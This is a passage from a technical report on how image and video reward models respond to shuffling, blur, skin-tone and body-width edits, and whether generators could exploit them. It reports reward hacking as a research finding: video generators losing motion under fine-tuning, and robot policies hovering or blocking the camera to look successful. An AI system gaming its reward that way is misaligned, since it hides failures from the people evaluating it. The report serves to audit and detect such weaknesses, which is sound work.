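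ResNet-50 scored 69.4%. A version trained only on style-transferred pictures scored 52.6%, although it does very well on the cat-and-elephant test. Adding such pictures to the normal training set raised the score slightly, to 73.3%. Training a network to put layout-free pictures in separate categories raised it to 98.6% but made the network no better at handling changes of style. Doshi and colleagues also found that style-transfer training did little for the anagram score. So if an audit of a scorer finds that changing a picture's texture leaves its score unchanged, that doesn't show that the score depends on how the parts fit together.

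The odd-one-out test has a weakness that the anagrams don't share. The synthetic pictures may contain small errors that the original lacks, and a network could find the odd one out from those errors alone. A transformer trained to fill in missing pixels scored 93.7%, higher than people, without training on layout-free pictures. It may have done better because it represents layout well, or because its training makes it sensitive to unnatural pixels.

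### Is a shuffled image too strange to score?

The most serious objection to all of these edits except anagrams is that no scorer was trained on shuffled or scrambled pictures, so its output for them could be more or less arbitrary. The overlay results justify this worry. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost half its accuracy on photographs with lines pasted over them, even though the arrangement of the objects had not changed.

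Training a network on shuffled pictures would make them familiar. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to tell which of four image generators made a picture. When trained and tested on pictures cut into 32-pixel tiles and shuffled, it was right 99.4% of the time, compared with 100% for intact pictures. Shuffled pictures evidently keep plenty of information that a CNN can learn to use. Training on them doesn't always work, though. *When Semantics Regulate* (2025) reports that several CNN and transformer detectors of AI-generated images got worse or failed to learn at all when trained on shuffled pictures, while a lightly fine-tuned CLIP encoder still worked.

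Retraining can't answer the question about scorers anyway. It shows what information a shuffled picture contains, and a retrained scorer is no longer the scorer under investigation. An experimenter has to leave the scorer alone and rule out the effects of strangeness with additional comparisons:

1. Shuffle both pictures in a pair, using the same rearrangement, and compare their scores with each other. If strangeness lowers both scores equally, it cancels. It may not be equal, because the seams in a high-contrast picture are harsher than those in a misty one, so the experimenter should also measure the size of the jumps at the seams.
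2. Use tiles aligned with the encoder's patches where the encoder has patches, and the grid overlay where it doesn't.
3. Check that the content has really gone, by asking people and a separate classifier to name what the shuffled pictures show. The answer depends on the subject. In Burgert and colleagues' class-by-class results, zebras, corn and stone walls depended unusually little on local shape. A shuffled stone wall is still a picture of a stone wall.
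4. Include an edit that does comparable damage and leaves the arrangement intact. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they erased vegetation or sky from street scenes. For each erased region they also erased a random region with the same number of pixels, to learn how much of the effect came from erasing anything at all.
5. Use several grid sizes and several random rearrangements for each. If the score depends on arrangement, it should fall progressively as the tiles shrink. A large drop at 2×2, when most objects are still in one piece, suggests that the scorer is reacting to the seams.
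6. Run the same pictures through the encoder as it was before preference training. Both versions then face equally strange inputs, and a difference between them is more likely to come from what the scorer learned from human choices.

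## What the score left after shuffling can and cannot show

Suppose an experimenter has taken those precautions, shuffled two pictures made for the same prompt, and found that the scorer still prefers the one it preferred before. The share of the preference that survives is the residual. For pictures x and y and a random shuffle S, it is

residual = average over S of [r(Sx) − r(Sy)] / [r(x) − r(y)]

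with the same prompt in all four scores. At 100% the preference is as strong as it was before the shuffle, at 0% it has gone, and a negative value means the scorer now prefers the other picture.

In an invented example, x scores 2.0 and y scores 0.5. After shuffling, their scores average −1.0 and −1.6. The margin falls from 1.5 to 0.6, so the residual is 0.6 / 1.5 = 40%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that a person picks x falls from 82% to 65%.

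A ratio of raw scores would be meaningless here. It would give −1.0 / 2.0 = −50% for x and −1.6 / 0.5 = −320% for y. Adding 10 to every score for this prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, but it changes the two ratios to 75% and 80%. The margins stay at 1.5 and 0.6, so the residual doesn't change. Multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the residual either, which helps when comparing scorers that use different scales.

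Near-ties can distort the average residual over many pairs. If one pair's margin falls from 1.5 to 0.6 after shuffling, its residual is 40%. If a second pair's margin rises from 0.05 to 0.2, its residual is 400%, and the mean of the two is 220%. It is safer to divide the sum of the margins after shuffling by the sum of the original margins, which gives 0.8 / 1.55, or 52%. Each margin here is the score of the image the scorer originally preferred minus the score of the other image.

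The residual also differs from a simpler test, which compares each picture with its own shuffled copy. If shuffling lowered both scores by exactly 3 points, to −1.0 and −2.5, the scorer would rate every intact picture above its shuffled copy and still have a residual of 100%.

### From a surviving margin to reward hacking

A high residual looks like evidence that a generator could hack the scorer. The argument runs as follows:

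1. Shuffling removes the semantic content of both pictures.
2. A margin between them survives.
3. So part of the scorer's preference needs no content.
4. So a generator can raise its score without producing better content.

Step 1 depends on the size of the tiles. People can still recognise most everyday objects after a coarse patch shuffle, so the remaining score margin may come from a well-drawn face in one picture and a deformed one in the other. Pixel shuffling removes that possibility. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) describes pixel-shuffled photographs as looking much like white noise to people, though they keep the pixel statistics of real photographs.

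Shuffled pixels keep their colours, which can be relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asks for an orange sunset and y is grey, a scatter of orange pixels fits the prompt better than a scatter of grey ones. Subtracting the scores cancels the part that depends only on the prompt, but not the part that depends on how well the colours fit it. An experimenter can estimate the size of this effect by scoring the same shuffled pair under many unrelated prompts. If the margin left after shuffling fell from 0.6 to 0.2 on average, two thirds of it would have depended on the prompt.

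Shuffled pictures are unfamiliar inputs, so their scores may be arbitrary (step 2). A margin that survives in a single pair proves little, because almost any two different inputs get different scores. But if the scores were arbitrary, y would score higher about as often as x, and the total margin over several hundred pairs would be near zero. A total well above zero therefore needs some cause connected with the original preference.

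The argument goes wrong most easily at step 3, and the three toy scorers from the start of the report show why. As before, m is the quality of the content and s is the appeal of the surface. Shuffling sets m to zero, and we assume it leaves s unchanged. Picture x has m = 1 and s = 0.8, and picture y has m = 0.5 and s = 0.2.

| Scorer | Score of x | Score of y | Margin | Margin after shuffling | Residual |
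|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m + s | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 29% |
| 4 × the smaller of m and s | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 × the larger of m and s | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 120% |

The residual is a share of the margin only for the first scorer, where surface appeal contributes 0.6 points of the 2.1-point margin whether or not the pictures have content. The third scorer has a residual of 120%, but its margin between the intact pictures would still be 2.0 if s were zero in both, so surface appeal contributes nothing to that preference. A high residual shows that surface properties are enough to produce a preference between two pictures that have no content. Concluding that they produce part of the preference between ordinary pictures requires a further assumption, roughly that the effects of content and surface add together.

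The same assumption matters when subtracting the score that survives a shuffle. *Incentivizing Temporal-Awareness in Egocentric Video Understanding Models* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about videos. The model receives the reward for its answer minus the reward for its answer when the frames are shuffled, so it gains only when frame order helps. Rewarding an image generator with r(x) − r(Sx) would work for the first toy scorer, because the difference is exactly 3m. With the third, x would get 0.8 and y would get 1.2, even though x has better content and a better surface.

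Step 4 goes from which pictures score highly to what a generator produces. For this step to hold, there must be some change to ordinary pictures that raises the score without improving them, and the optimiser must find it. The generator doesn't have to produce shuffled pictures.

In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested both the reward and the optimisation. The content their control removes is motion. They took clips from video-editing models and made three versions of each with less motion. One holds every second frame, another holds every fourth, and the third repeats the first frame throughout. When scoring the original and its three versions, a composite reward that partly measures how alike neighbouring frames are gave its highest score to a version with less motion in 97% of cases. Two learned video rewards, VideoScore-v1.1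 and VideoReward, did so in 80% and 76%.

Those last two figures are weaker evidence of a problem than they seem, because three of the four clips have less motion than the original, so a reward that chose at random would reach 75%. The learned rewards' overall scores mostly don't separate the clips, whereas the composite clearly favours the stiller ones. People clearly preferred the original, which beat the two versions with held frames in 96% and 98% of votes by 25 raters.

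Optimising against the rewards gave mixed results. Li and colleagues found no comparable loss of motion under best-of-n selection, where the candidates were the generator's natural outputs. Fine-tuning the editing model UniVideo against the composite cut motion by 61%, while a CLIP-based measure of how well the video matched its text improved. Fine-tuning a second model, CogVideoX-2b, against the same composite raised motion by 19%, though that test used only eight source videos. Fine-tuning against VideoScore, which was close to chance in the first test, cut motion in both models, by 21% and 42%. A weakness in the reward therefore made hacking possible, but the first test alone would not have predicted which generators lost motion.

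### Why a residual of zero doesn't clear a scorer

The second toy scorer has a residual of zero because it gives nothing for an attractive surface when there is no content. Its scores for ordinary pictures still depend heavily on the surface. Raising s from 0.2 to 0.5 in picture y raises the picture's score from 0.8 to 2.0 with no change in content. A real scorer could behave similarly if it rewarded strong colours only around a recognisable subject. Shuffling would remove the subject and therefore the reward for colour, but a generator that produces recognisable subjects could still score higher by using strong colours.

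Pixel shuffling can also hide a preference, because it produces rougher noise from a high-contrast picture than from a flat one. If a scorer gives higher scores to photographs with more contrast and lower scores to noisier images, the two effects oppose each other on the shuffled pair. The residual could then be zero or negative even though contrast decided the original preference.

Reward hacking can also work through content, which this kind of shuffle would not detect. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes robots trained with a reward model that estimates task progress from video. When the reward model had learned only from near-expert recordings, the robots more often found ways to look successful. They hovered near the target object, lined up their pose, or blocked the camera's view of a failure. A gripper hovering near a cup is part of the scene's content, so shuffling the image would remove that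 cue, and the reward could have a low residual but still be easy to exploit.

A scorer can likewise depend on an intact scene and still miss the content relevant to the task. In *PRM-as-a-Judge*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,800 pairs of moments from recordings of manipulation tasks, some performed by people. Models had to judge whether the second moment was closer to the task's completion than the first. Measures based on CLIP similarity were right 46–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model trained on progress through such tasks reached 83%.

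### Shuffling tests of reward models

A brief search found no published test of PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward or the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor on pixel-shuffled or patch-shuffled pictures, plain noise or blank images. Such tests may exist, but the evidence available here does not show how much of these models' scores remains after shuffling.

Claims about what these scorers rely on are more common than tests of them. *Reward-Forcing* (2026) states that ImageReward focuses mainly on texture-level details, to explain why a video generator lost more than ten percentage points of motion when it was trained on the scores of randomly chosen frames instead of the last frame. But ImageReward rates one frame at a time, so it can't measure motion across frames whether or not it relies on texture, and the loss of motion is not evidence that it does.

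In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) cut each of 1,000 generated video clips into six segments and rearranged them so that no segment stayed in place. They used the clips with the most motion, because a change of order is hard to see in a still scene. Nine reward models scored each original and its shuffled copy under the same prompt. The benchmark treats the original as the better clip, and human raters agreed on all 45 pairs they checked.

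The table shows how often some of the models rated the original higher. The middle column leaves out ties. The last column gives the results of a contrasting test, in which the worse clip came from a smaller generator.

| Rater | Original vs shuffled copy | Same, ties left out | Original vs smaller generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8% | 61.0% | 77.9% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 54.2% | 57.9% | 82.4% |
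| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 52.6% | 53.1% | 86.7% |
| PickScore | 45.0% | 45.0% | 89.6% |
| VisionReward | 27.7% | 47.4% | 86.3% |
| People | 100% | | 98% |

VisionReward scored only 27.7%, mainly because it gave many pairs equal scores, and the first column counts ties as wrong. PickScore rates frames separately, so the order of events can't affect its result directly. That result probably reflects small differences in which frames were sampled. Showing the models more frames didn't solve the problem. VideoReward rose to 66.1% at best, and the general-purpose model GPT-4.1 got worse. However, Li and colleagues taught the skill to two small reward models by training them on pairs of this kind, and the models reached 84.9% and 89.5% on new prompts.

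A reward model that completely ignored frame order would give each clip and its shuffled copy the same score, so its residual under this shuffle would be 100%. That residual would not show whether the model relies on low-level statistics, because the shuffle leaves the objects in every frame in place. These results do show that a model can rank generators well while missing a disturbance that every human rater noticed.

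Reward models for robots show a similar pattern, though the measurements are weaker. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, shuffled neighbouring frames in expert recordings of simulated tasks. The average reward changed by +0.1% for ReWiND, −0.6% for Diffusion Reward and −10.2% for VIPER. Shifting the camera, which leaves the robot's actions unchanged, changed the three models' rewards by 43–60%, and strong lighting changes altered them by 30–50%.

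The contrast is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The shuffling figures keep their sign, so increases in some videos can cancel decreases in others, while the camera and lighting figures give only the size of the change. All the figures are percentages of a raw reward, so they depend on where that reward's zero lies. This makes them a poor basis for ranking the three models against each other or against the paper's proposed model, whose reward fell by 22.2%.

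Counting unchanged decisions avoids the problem of the zero. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) asks a model five-way questions about the order of events, shuffles the frames, and records how many answers stay the same. Answering at random would leave about 20% unchanged. An experimenter could apply the same count to a scorer's choices between two pictures, where arbitrary scores would leave about half unchanged. But the count doesn't measure how strong each preference is. In the example with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, x wins before and after the shuffle, so the choice counts as unchanged even though the margin has shrunk by 60%.

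The nearest experiment on noise uses substitutes for the scorers. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) adds small reward heads to a frozen image generator so that they can rate a picture while it is still mostly noise. Over 800 images, their rankings had a correlation of 0.76–0.83 with the ordinary scorers' rankings of the finished pictures. A heavily noised picture evidently still contains much of what determines its score. But these heads were built for noisy inputs, and the noise doesn't remove all the content, so the result doesn't show how PickScore itself would rate pure noise.

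### Taking the picture away

Replacing both pictures in a pair with the same grey square makes the margin zero for any scorer, so blank images can't provide a residual for the pair. Scoring the square under many prompts would still show how much scores vary with the prompt alone.

Removing the image is more informative for reward models that judge written answers. These models receive an image, a question and two answers, so they can still compare the answers without the image. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained such models on three preference datasets and tested each on held-out pairs from its own dataset. Removing the image at test time lowered accuracy by only 2.8 points on average.

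| Dataset | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 82.5% |
| POVID | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| RLHF-V | 87.0% | 84.3% |

The POVID dataset shows how this can happen. Its bad answers are good answers with errors inserted, and the insertions often added description the question hadn't asked for. A model can learn to reject the extra description without checking it against the image. Answer length alone doesn't explain the result, since models trained without images remained accurate on pairs balanced for length.

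Small losses like these don't prove that a model ignores the image when it has one. The text and the image may point to the same answer, in which case either is enough. Li and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the text is misleading. With the image available, accuracy fell from 91.4% on a model's own dataset to 68.1% on the other two. On test pairs from other datasets, the full models were 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs a text-only model got wrong than on those it got right. Some of the pairs it got wrong are probably difficult or badly labelled, which would lower any model's accuracy, but a gap that large is good evidence of a text shortcut. Not everything learned from text is a shortcut, however. *BaseReward* (2025) reports that text data improves multimodal reward models.

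The finding doesn't transfer directly to image scorers, because when two pictures share a prompt, the text can't favour either of them. The corresponding shortcut for an image scorer is to judge the picture without the prompt. The aesthetic predictor, which does this, matched 76.8% of choices on HPSv2's test set.

Another shortcut is to recognise which generator made each picture, which requires neither the prompt nor an understanding of the scene. *IsoVRBench* reports that the names of the two generators are enough to predict 74.1–78.2% of the labels in video preference benchmarks, so a model that identified generators by their style could agree with people most of the time. Generator style also survives shuffling. Peng and colleagues' classifier identified a picture's source 99.4% of the time from shuffled 32-pixel tiles. Pairs that mix generators could therefore produce a high residual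 because one generator usually makes better pictures and leaves a recognisable texture. An experimenter can avoid this by taking both pictures in each pair from the same generator.

### How much would survive for people?

Even a perfect model of human preference would keep some margin after shuffling, because people's taste in colour and contrast doesn't depend entirely on content. A residual of 40% is too high only if people judging the same pictures would show a smaller one.

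In *Aesthetics Without Semantics*, Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025) studied how people rate images with little content to react to. They collected photographs of landscapes, rocks, trees and water, leaving out people, animals and manufactured objects. Forty students then made some of them as beautiful or as ugly as possible by adjusting lightness, contrast, colour, blur, noise and phase scrambling. Software applied the uglifying edits to another 2,951 photographs. The final set has 10,426 images, each with 100 ratings from 1 to 5 by people who had not done the editing.

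The raters mostly agreed with the editors, giving low ratings to most of the deliberately uglified images and medium or high ratings to most of the beautified ones. So surface edits can change human judgements a great deal when all the images show natural scenery. Not all the edits were purely low-level, though, because heavy phase scrambling also destroys the landscape and the software allowed cropping.

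Parraga and colleagues also found that adding ugly images to a collection of attractive ones can weaken or even reverse the relation between an image feature and its rating. A correlation between contrast and human preference among attractive pictures may therefore not hold for ugly ones. For the same reason, a human baseline measured on landscape photographs can't replace one measured on the generated pictures that a scorer compares.

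For ordinary pictures, content seems to matter more than visual statistics. Chang and Wu (2025), in *Decoding Sensory Valuation in Complex Visual Images*, used over 200 features to predict how much pleasure people took in nearly 7,000 photographs and paintings. Semantic properties had the strongest influence for photographs, and features of information processing, such as how the parts of an image are organised, had the strongest for paintings. Visual statistics had the smallest influence on both, though it was statistically significant. The work is a conference abstract without effect sizes, so it supports a ranking of these influences but not an estimate of a human residual. It is also hard to separate the effects of correlated features in a regression. Colour, for example, may appear to have little influence if semantic features already predict it.

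In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) compared human beauty ratings of 347 images with ratings by GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were leading general-purpose models in June 2025. They predicted both sets of ratings from image features and measured how much each feature contributed. For both humans and models, how much people liked the content contributed most, followed by how willing they were to share the picture.

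This is weaker support for the importance of content than it appears. Both leading features are subjective ratings, and someone who finds a photograph beautiful is likely to say they like what it shows, so surface appeal could have influenced that answer. The models also hadn't been trained as image scorers, so their agreement with people doesn't carry over to PickScore or HPSv2.

None of the three studies asked people to choose between shuffled pictures, so a human residual can't be calculated from their data. The human residual is the log-odds of people choosing x over y when the pair is shuffled, divided by the log-odds when it is intact. If 80% choose the intact x and 60% choose the shuffled x, the log-odds fall from 1.39 to 0.41, which gives a human residual of 29%. These numbers are invented, like those for the scorer. A scorer with a residual of 40% would then retain more of its preference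 than people do. If 65% of people chose the shuffled x, the human residual would be 45%, and the scorer's 40% would not indicate that it relies too heavily on surface properties.

The comparison is fair only if people receive the same prompt, the same shuffled pictures and the original annotators' instructions. Differences in individual taste can also cancel out in the group result. According to Parraga and colleagues, earlier experiments found that people agree fairly well about real-world scenes but much less about novel images of other kinds. If half the raters prefer a warm scatter of pixels and half a cool one, the group's residual is zero even though everyone has a preference. A scorer trained on the pooled choices should then have a residual close to zero as well.

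The human residual is the right comparison because training aims to reproduce human choices, including people's tastes in surface features. But it covers only the colours and contrasts in the test pairs, so it won't show when people stop preferring more saturation.

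## How scores respond when one surface property is changed

Shuffling tests a scorer on pictures that have lost their content. The alternative is to leave the content in place, change one surface property by a known amount and record how the score moves. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, did this with LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2. (This is a different Xu from the first author of *ImageReward*.)

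The main experiment used 210 photographs of faces from FairFace, a public collection labelled by race and gender. Xu made seven versions of each, shifting the skin's lightness by −15, −10, −5, 0, +5, +10 or +15 units, for a total of 1,470 pictures. The units come from CIELAB, a colour system that records lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), separately from colour. The rest of the picture stayed the same, apart from a soft transition at the edge of the skin. A parallel set started from 54 faces made with the image generator SDXL, covering three scenes, three random seeds and six skin tones. The three scorers that take a prompt always received the text "a photo".

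Xu asked whether scorers favour lighter or darker skin. The same data show how scores respond to a low-level edit, but skin tone also carries meaning for viewers. A change in score could therefore reflect either the pixels or the person they seem to show, so the audit needs placebo edits.

### The inverted U

For face i and a shift of d units, the quantity of interest is

Δ_i(d) = score of face i shifted by d − score of the original face i

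Averaging over all faces gives a curve that passes through zero at d = 0. If the curve is an upside-down U peaking there, the unaltered pictures have the highest average score. Xu interprets this shape as a "fidelity preference", meaning that any change from the original lowers the score, rather than a preference for one end of the skin-tone scale.

Two numbers summarise the curve. The fidelity index is the size of the penalty on both sides, and the asymmetry is the directional preference that remains, which should be near zero if both sides fall equally. The paper defines them only in words. Formulas that fit its signs, and its use of the two most extreme edits in the body-width test, would be

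fidelity index = −[Δ(+15) + Δ(−15)] / 2

asymmetry = Δ(+15) − Δ(−15)

where Δ is the average over faces. LAION-Aesthetics has an index of 0.074 and an asymmetry of 0.032 on real faces. On this reading, its score falls by 0.058 when the skin is 15 units lighter and by 0.090 when it is 15 units darker. If Xu also halves the asymmetry, the two drops are 0.042 and 0.106.

In an inverted U, the score falls on both sides, which a positive index alone doesn't show. The index is also 0.1 when the score rises by 0.1 on one side and falls by 0.3 on the other. A straight line fitted to the scores would be even more misleading, because its slope depends on how much of the range lies on each side of the peak.

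| Scorer | Index, real faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Index, synthetic faces | Asymmetry, synthetic faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.074 | 0.032 | −0.005* | −0.211 |
| PickScore | 0.088 | −0.008* | 0.256 | −0.051* |
| ImageReward | 0.012* | 0.016* | −0.019* | 0.014* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | 0.0022 | 0.0013 | −0.0027 |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

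On real faces, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore both show the inverted U, but the effects are small. The LAION-Aesthetics effect of 0.074 is a fifth of the gap between the median scores of realist and cubist paintings in the audit by Taylor and colleagues. For PickScore, the original's lead of 0.088 corresponds to a predicted 52% chance that a person picks it.

The word "fidelity" also overstates what the average curve shows about individual faces. Suppose a scorer computes −(lightness − 50)²/1,000, so its score always peaks at a lightness of 50. Two faces with lightness 40 and 60 both score −0.1. Lightening both by 15 units gives −0.025 and −0.625, and darkening both gives the same two scores in reverse order. The average falls by 0.225 either way, producing a symmetrical inverted U. Yet each face would score higher if its lightness moved towards 50, so neither original is at its own peak,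 and the scorer consistently rates medium skin highest.

If a scorer favours one fixed level of lightness, separating the faces by group should show dark faces gaining from lightening and light faces gaining from darkening. Xu compared FairFace's seven population groups and found reliable differences only for HPSv2. These were the opposite of that pattern, since HPSv2 scored white and Middle Eastern faces higher when they were lightened and Black faces higher when they were darkened. The data therefore don't support this explanation, though 30 faces per group is too few to rule it out for the other scorers.

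### Placebo edits

If the penalty comes from skin tone, the same edit elsewhere in the picture should have little effect on the score. Xu therefore applied the same lightness shifts to everything except the skin. Two further placebos changed the whole picture, one by rotating its hues by up to 30 degrees and the other by softening it. All three used the same 210 real faces. The table gives the fidelity index for each edit, where a negative number means the edit raised the score.

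| Scorer | Lightness of skin | Lightness of everything else | Hue rotation | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.436 |
| PickScore | 0.088 | 0.108 | 0.095 | −0.354 |
| ImageReward | 0.012* | 0.010* | −0.040 | 0.162 |
| HPSv2 | −0.0008 | −0.0020 | −0.0039 | −0.0132 |

\* The 95% interval includes zero.

For LAION-Aesthetics, the penalty outside the skin is 0.81 times the penalty on it (95% interval 0.54 to 1.19). For PickScore, the ratio is 1.22 (0.91 to 1.62). Both intervals include 1, and Xu concludes that the penalty isn't specific to skin. That is reasonable, although the LAION-Aesthetics data are also consistent with a penalty outside the skin that is only about half the penalty on it.

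The two lightness edits may have matching effects because making a face 10 units lighter than its surroundings creates the same mismatch as making the surroundings 10 units darker than the face. A scorer that penalizes oddly lit faces would give both edits lower scores. Shifting the lightness of the whole picture would separate the explanations, since it changes every pixel without creating a mismatch, but the audit doesn't include this test. Rotating the hue of the whole picture also lowers both scores, so a mismatch can't be the only cause.

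Blur produced the largest effects. It lowered LAION-Aesthetics scores by 0.436 points, more than the gap between realist and cubist paintings and about six times the drop for changed skin. That ratio depends on the amount of blur, because pixels of blur cannot be converted into units of lightness. The strongest setting was a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, which leaves only 6% of the amplitude of detail that repeats every 8 pixels.

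PickScore's scores instead rose with stronger blur. The softened copy led by 0.354 on average, which corresponds to a 59% predicted chance that a person would choose it. Xu calls this a mild sign of reward hacking, but the audit involved no optimisation, so it is at most a scoring error. It may not be an error at all, since people may like a softened portrait and the audit had no human raters.

The blur test also can't show an inverted U, because it includes no version sharper than the original. The other tests change the original in two opposite directions, such as lighter and darker. In the blur test, one side of the curve is Gaussian blur and the other is shrinking and re-enlarging the picture, and both make it softer. LAION-Aesthetics might have scored an artificially sharpened copy even higher than the original.

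These results make "fidelity" a doubtful name for what the scorers respond to. A scorer receives only the edited picture, so it can't measure how far that picture is from the original. Something in the edited picture must lower the score, such as implausible lighting, unusual colour or missing detail. Xu limits the claim to particular scorers and edits. LAION-Aesthetics significantly penalises all four edits, PickScore three, ImageReward only blur, and HPSv2 none.

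ImageReward's index values are small, but its effects on individual faces could be larger, because gains for some faces cancel losses for others in the index. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) avoids this cancellation by measuring sensitivity as the median absolute change in score. An absolute measure loses the direction of the effect, so signed and absolute measures are both useful in an audit of surface sensitivity.

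### HPSv2 and its narrow scale

Xu calls HPSv2 practically insensitive to skin lightness because its index is about 90 times smaller than that of LAION-Aesthetics, but the scorers use different units and the paper reports no standardisation of the scores. HPSv2's scores are unscaled inner products, typically near 0.27, while PickScore multiplies its inner products by a learned factor, which in CLIP models is usually close to 100. The audit's PickScore figures must include that factor, because blur could hardly move an unscaled inner product by 0.354. So much of the apparent gap between HPSv2 and PickScore is a difference in units.

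HPSv2 and ImageReward scores are on very different scales. *TTS-VAR* (2025), a method that uses scorers to choose among partly generated images, converts the two scores to a common range before averaging them. When it selected between two candidates with ImageReward, the average ImageReward score rose by 0.159 and the average HPSv2 score by 0.0037. In Xu's audit, blur produced a change of 0.0132, more than three times that HPSv2 gain.

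For another comparison, Wu and colleagues' project page, *HPS v2* (2023), lists HPSv2's average benchmark scores, multiplied by 100, for images from 22 generators. On version 2.0, Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages 26.95 and the much newer SDXL Refiner averages 27.80, a gap of 0.0085 in the audit's units. On version 2.1, the gap between the same two generators is 0.0599. Xu doesn't specify the version, so the table compares the HPSv2 results with both.

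| Edit | Rise in HPSv2 score | Share of the gap, version 2.0 | Share of the gap, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness of skin | 0.0008 | 9% | 1% |
| Lightness of everything else | 0.0020 | 24% | 3% |
| Hue rotation | 0.0039 | 46% | 7% |
| Blur | 0.0132 | 155% | 22% |

The conclusion about skin still holds, because the effect is small by either measure, but HPSv2 does respond substantially to some surface edits. Softening a face raises its score on version 2.0 by more than the whole improvement from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to SDXL Refiner, and on version 2.1 by over a fifth of that improvement. PickScore rises too, so two scorers built on CLIP-H and trained on human choices both give higher scores to blurred faces.

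This comparison is rough because the benchmark averages cover many prompts and the audit used one. Dividing each index by the spread of that scorer's ratings of the 210 unedited faces would put all four on a common scale. Ratios within one scorer, such as 0.81 and 1.22, don't need this correction.

### Why the synthetic faces misled

On synthetic faces, LAION-Aesthetics scored darker versions higher and lighter versions lower across the whole range, with an asymmetry of −0.211. On real faces, the asymmetry was +0.032, more than six times smaller and in the opposite direction, so testing only synthetic faces would have been misleading.

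Selection made the discrepancy larger. Xu used each scorer to select the best of four candidates and compared the skin tone in the selected images with that in random picks. Xu measured skin tone by the individual typology angle, arctan((L* − 50)/b*), where L* is lightness and b* is the position between blue and yellow, so lighter skin has a larger angle.

| Scorer | Change in angle, synthetic faces | Change in angle, real faces |
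|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −26.1° | +0.2°* |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | −0.2°* | −1.3°* |

\* Not statistically significant.

A drop of 26 degrees is about one level on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. Best-of-n can produce a shift of this size from a slight slope because it uses only the order of the scores. If four copies of a face differ only in lightness and each darker step adds 0.01 points, the darkest copy is always chosen. HPSv2's small units don't reduce this effect, since multiplying all its scores by 100 would leave every choice unchanged. In ordinary use, candidates also differ in pose, composition and drawing errors, which would often outweigh a difference of 0.01 points.

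Xu compared three readings (index, asymmetry and selection) for each of the four scorers. Only four of the twelve readings were significant on both sets with opposite signs, and three of those came from HPSv2. PickScore's results kept their direction but shrank between the two sets.

Xu attributes the discrepancy to differences in lighting and composition that SDXL introduces when it draws different skin tones. This explains why comparing separate pictures is unreliable, but it doesn't fully explain the asymmetry, which comes from comparing each picture with its own edited copies. Any amount that composition adds to the scores of all versions of a picture cancels out in that comparison.

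The asymmetry could instead come from the faces' starting lightness. If all the synthetic faces started at 60, the imaginary scorer whose score peaks at a lightness of 50 would raise its score by 0.075 when they were darkened by 15 units and lower it by 0.525 when they were lightened by the same amount. The same scorer would show no asymmetry on real faces spread evenly around 50. It is unknown whether SDXL's faces were too bright in this sense, and differences in sharpness or framing could have a similar effect.

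The error margins on the synthetic result are also too narrow, because the resampling treats the 54 faces as independent pictures. The faces come from nine combinations of scene and seed, each drawn in six skin tones.

Real faces are the right test for filtering web photographs, but the synthetic result is still relevant to best-of-n selection and generator training. Both apply scorers to generated pictures, so a quirk that appears only on SDXL's output could affect what users get. Because the two results differ, a number measured on one kind of image can't be assumed to hold for the other.

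### Body width and deformation

Xu applied the same approach to body shape, stretching or squeezing the torso in 54 synthetic pictures to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its original width. Three scorers again gave the unaltered version the highest average score, with indices of 0.110 for LAION-Aesthetics, 0.078 for PickScore and 0.040 for ImageReward. This could look like a preference for average bodies.

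But stretching a torso also distorts the pixels around it. Xu measured this distortion as the largest sideways displacement divided by the image width. It was 0.149 at the narrowest setting, 0 for the original and 0.099 at the widest, so distortion rises in both directions from the original, as the scores fall. Among versions of the same picture, scores correlated at −0.40 with distortion and 0.00 with the measured width of the silhouette. Xu concludes that the test measured a response to deformation and can't measure bias about body shape.

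The second correlation is weak evidence that width is irrelevant, because the width measurement failed. Measured width hardly changed when the torso did, and the known amount of stretching explained only 2% of its variation. No analysis of these pictures can separate distortion from distance to the original body shape, since both grow together. Scorers might be responding to smeared pixels or to a torso that no longer fits its head and legs, which is a matter of content.

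The skin test avoids most of these problems. Shifting the skin tone leaves the composition unchanged, keeps every pixel within the range of displayable colours, and moves the measured tone in the expected direction for about 98% of faces. Xu proposes that an audit of any attribute should likewise use an edit that preserves composition, causes few artefacts, and whose size can be measured reliably. A small trial avoided stretching by using photographs of 62 athletes with different natural body shapes. LAION-Aesthetics and HPSv2 at first seemed to score some shapes lower, but neither relation remained significant after controlling for height, sex and sport.

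### Sensitivity without a comparison to content

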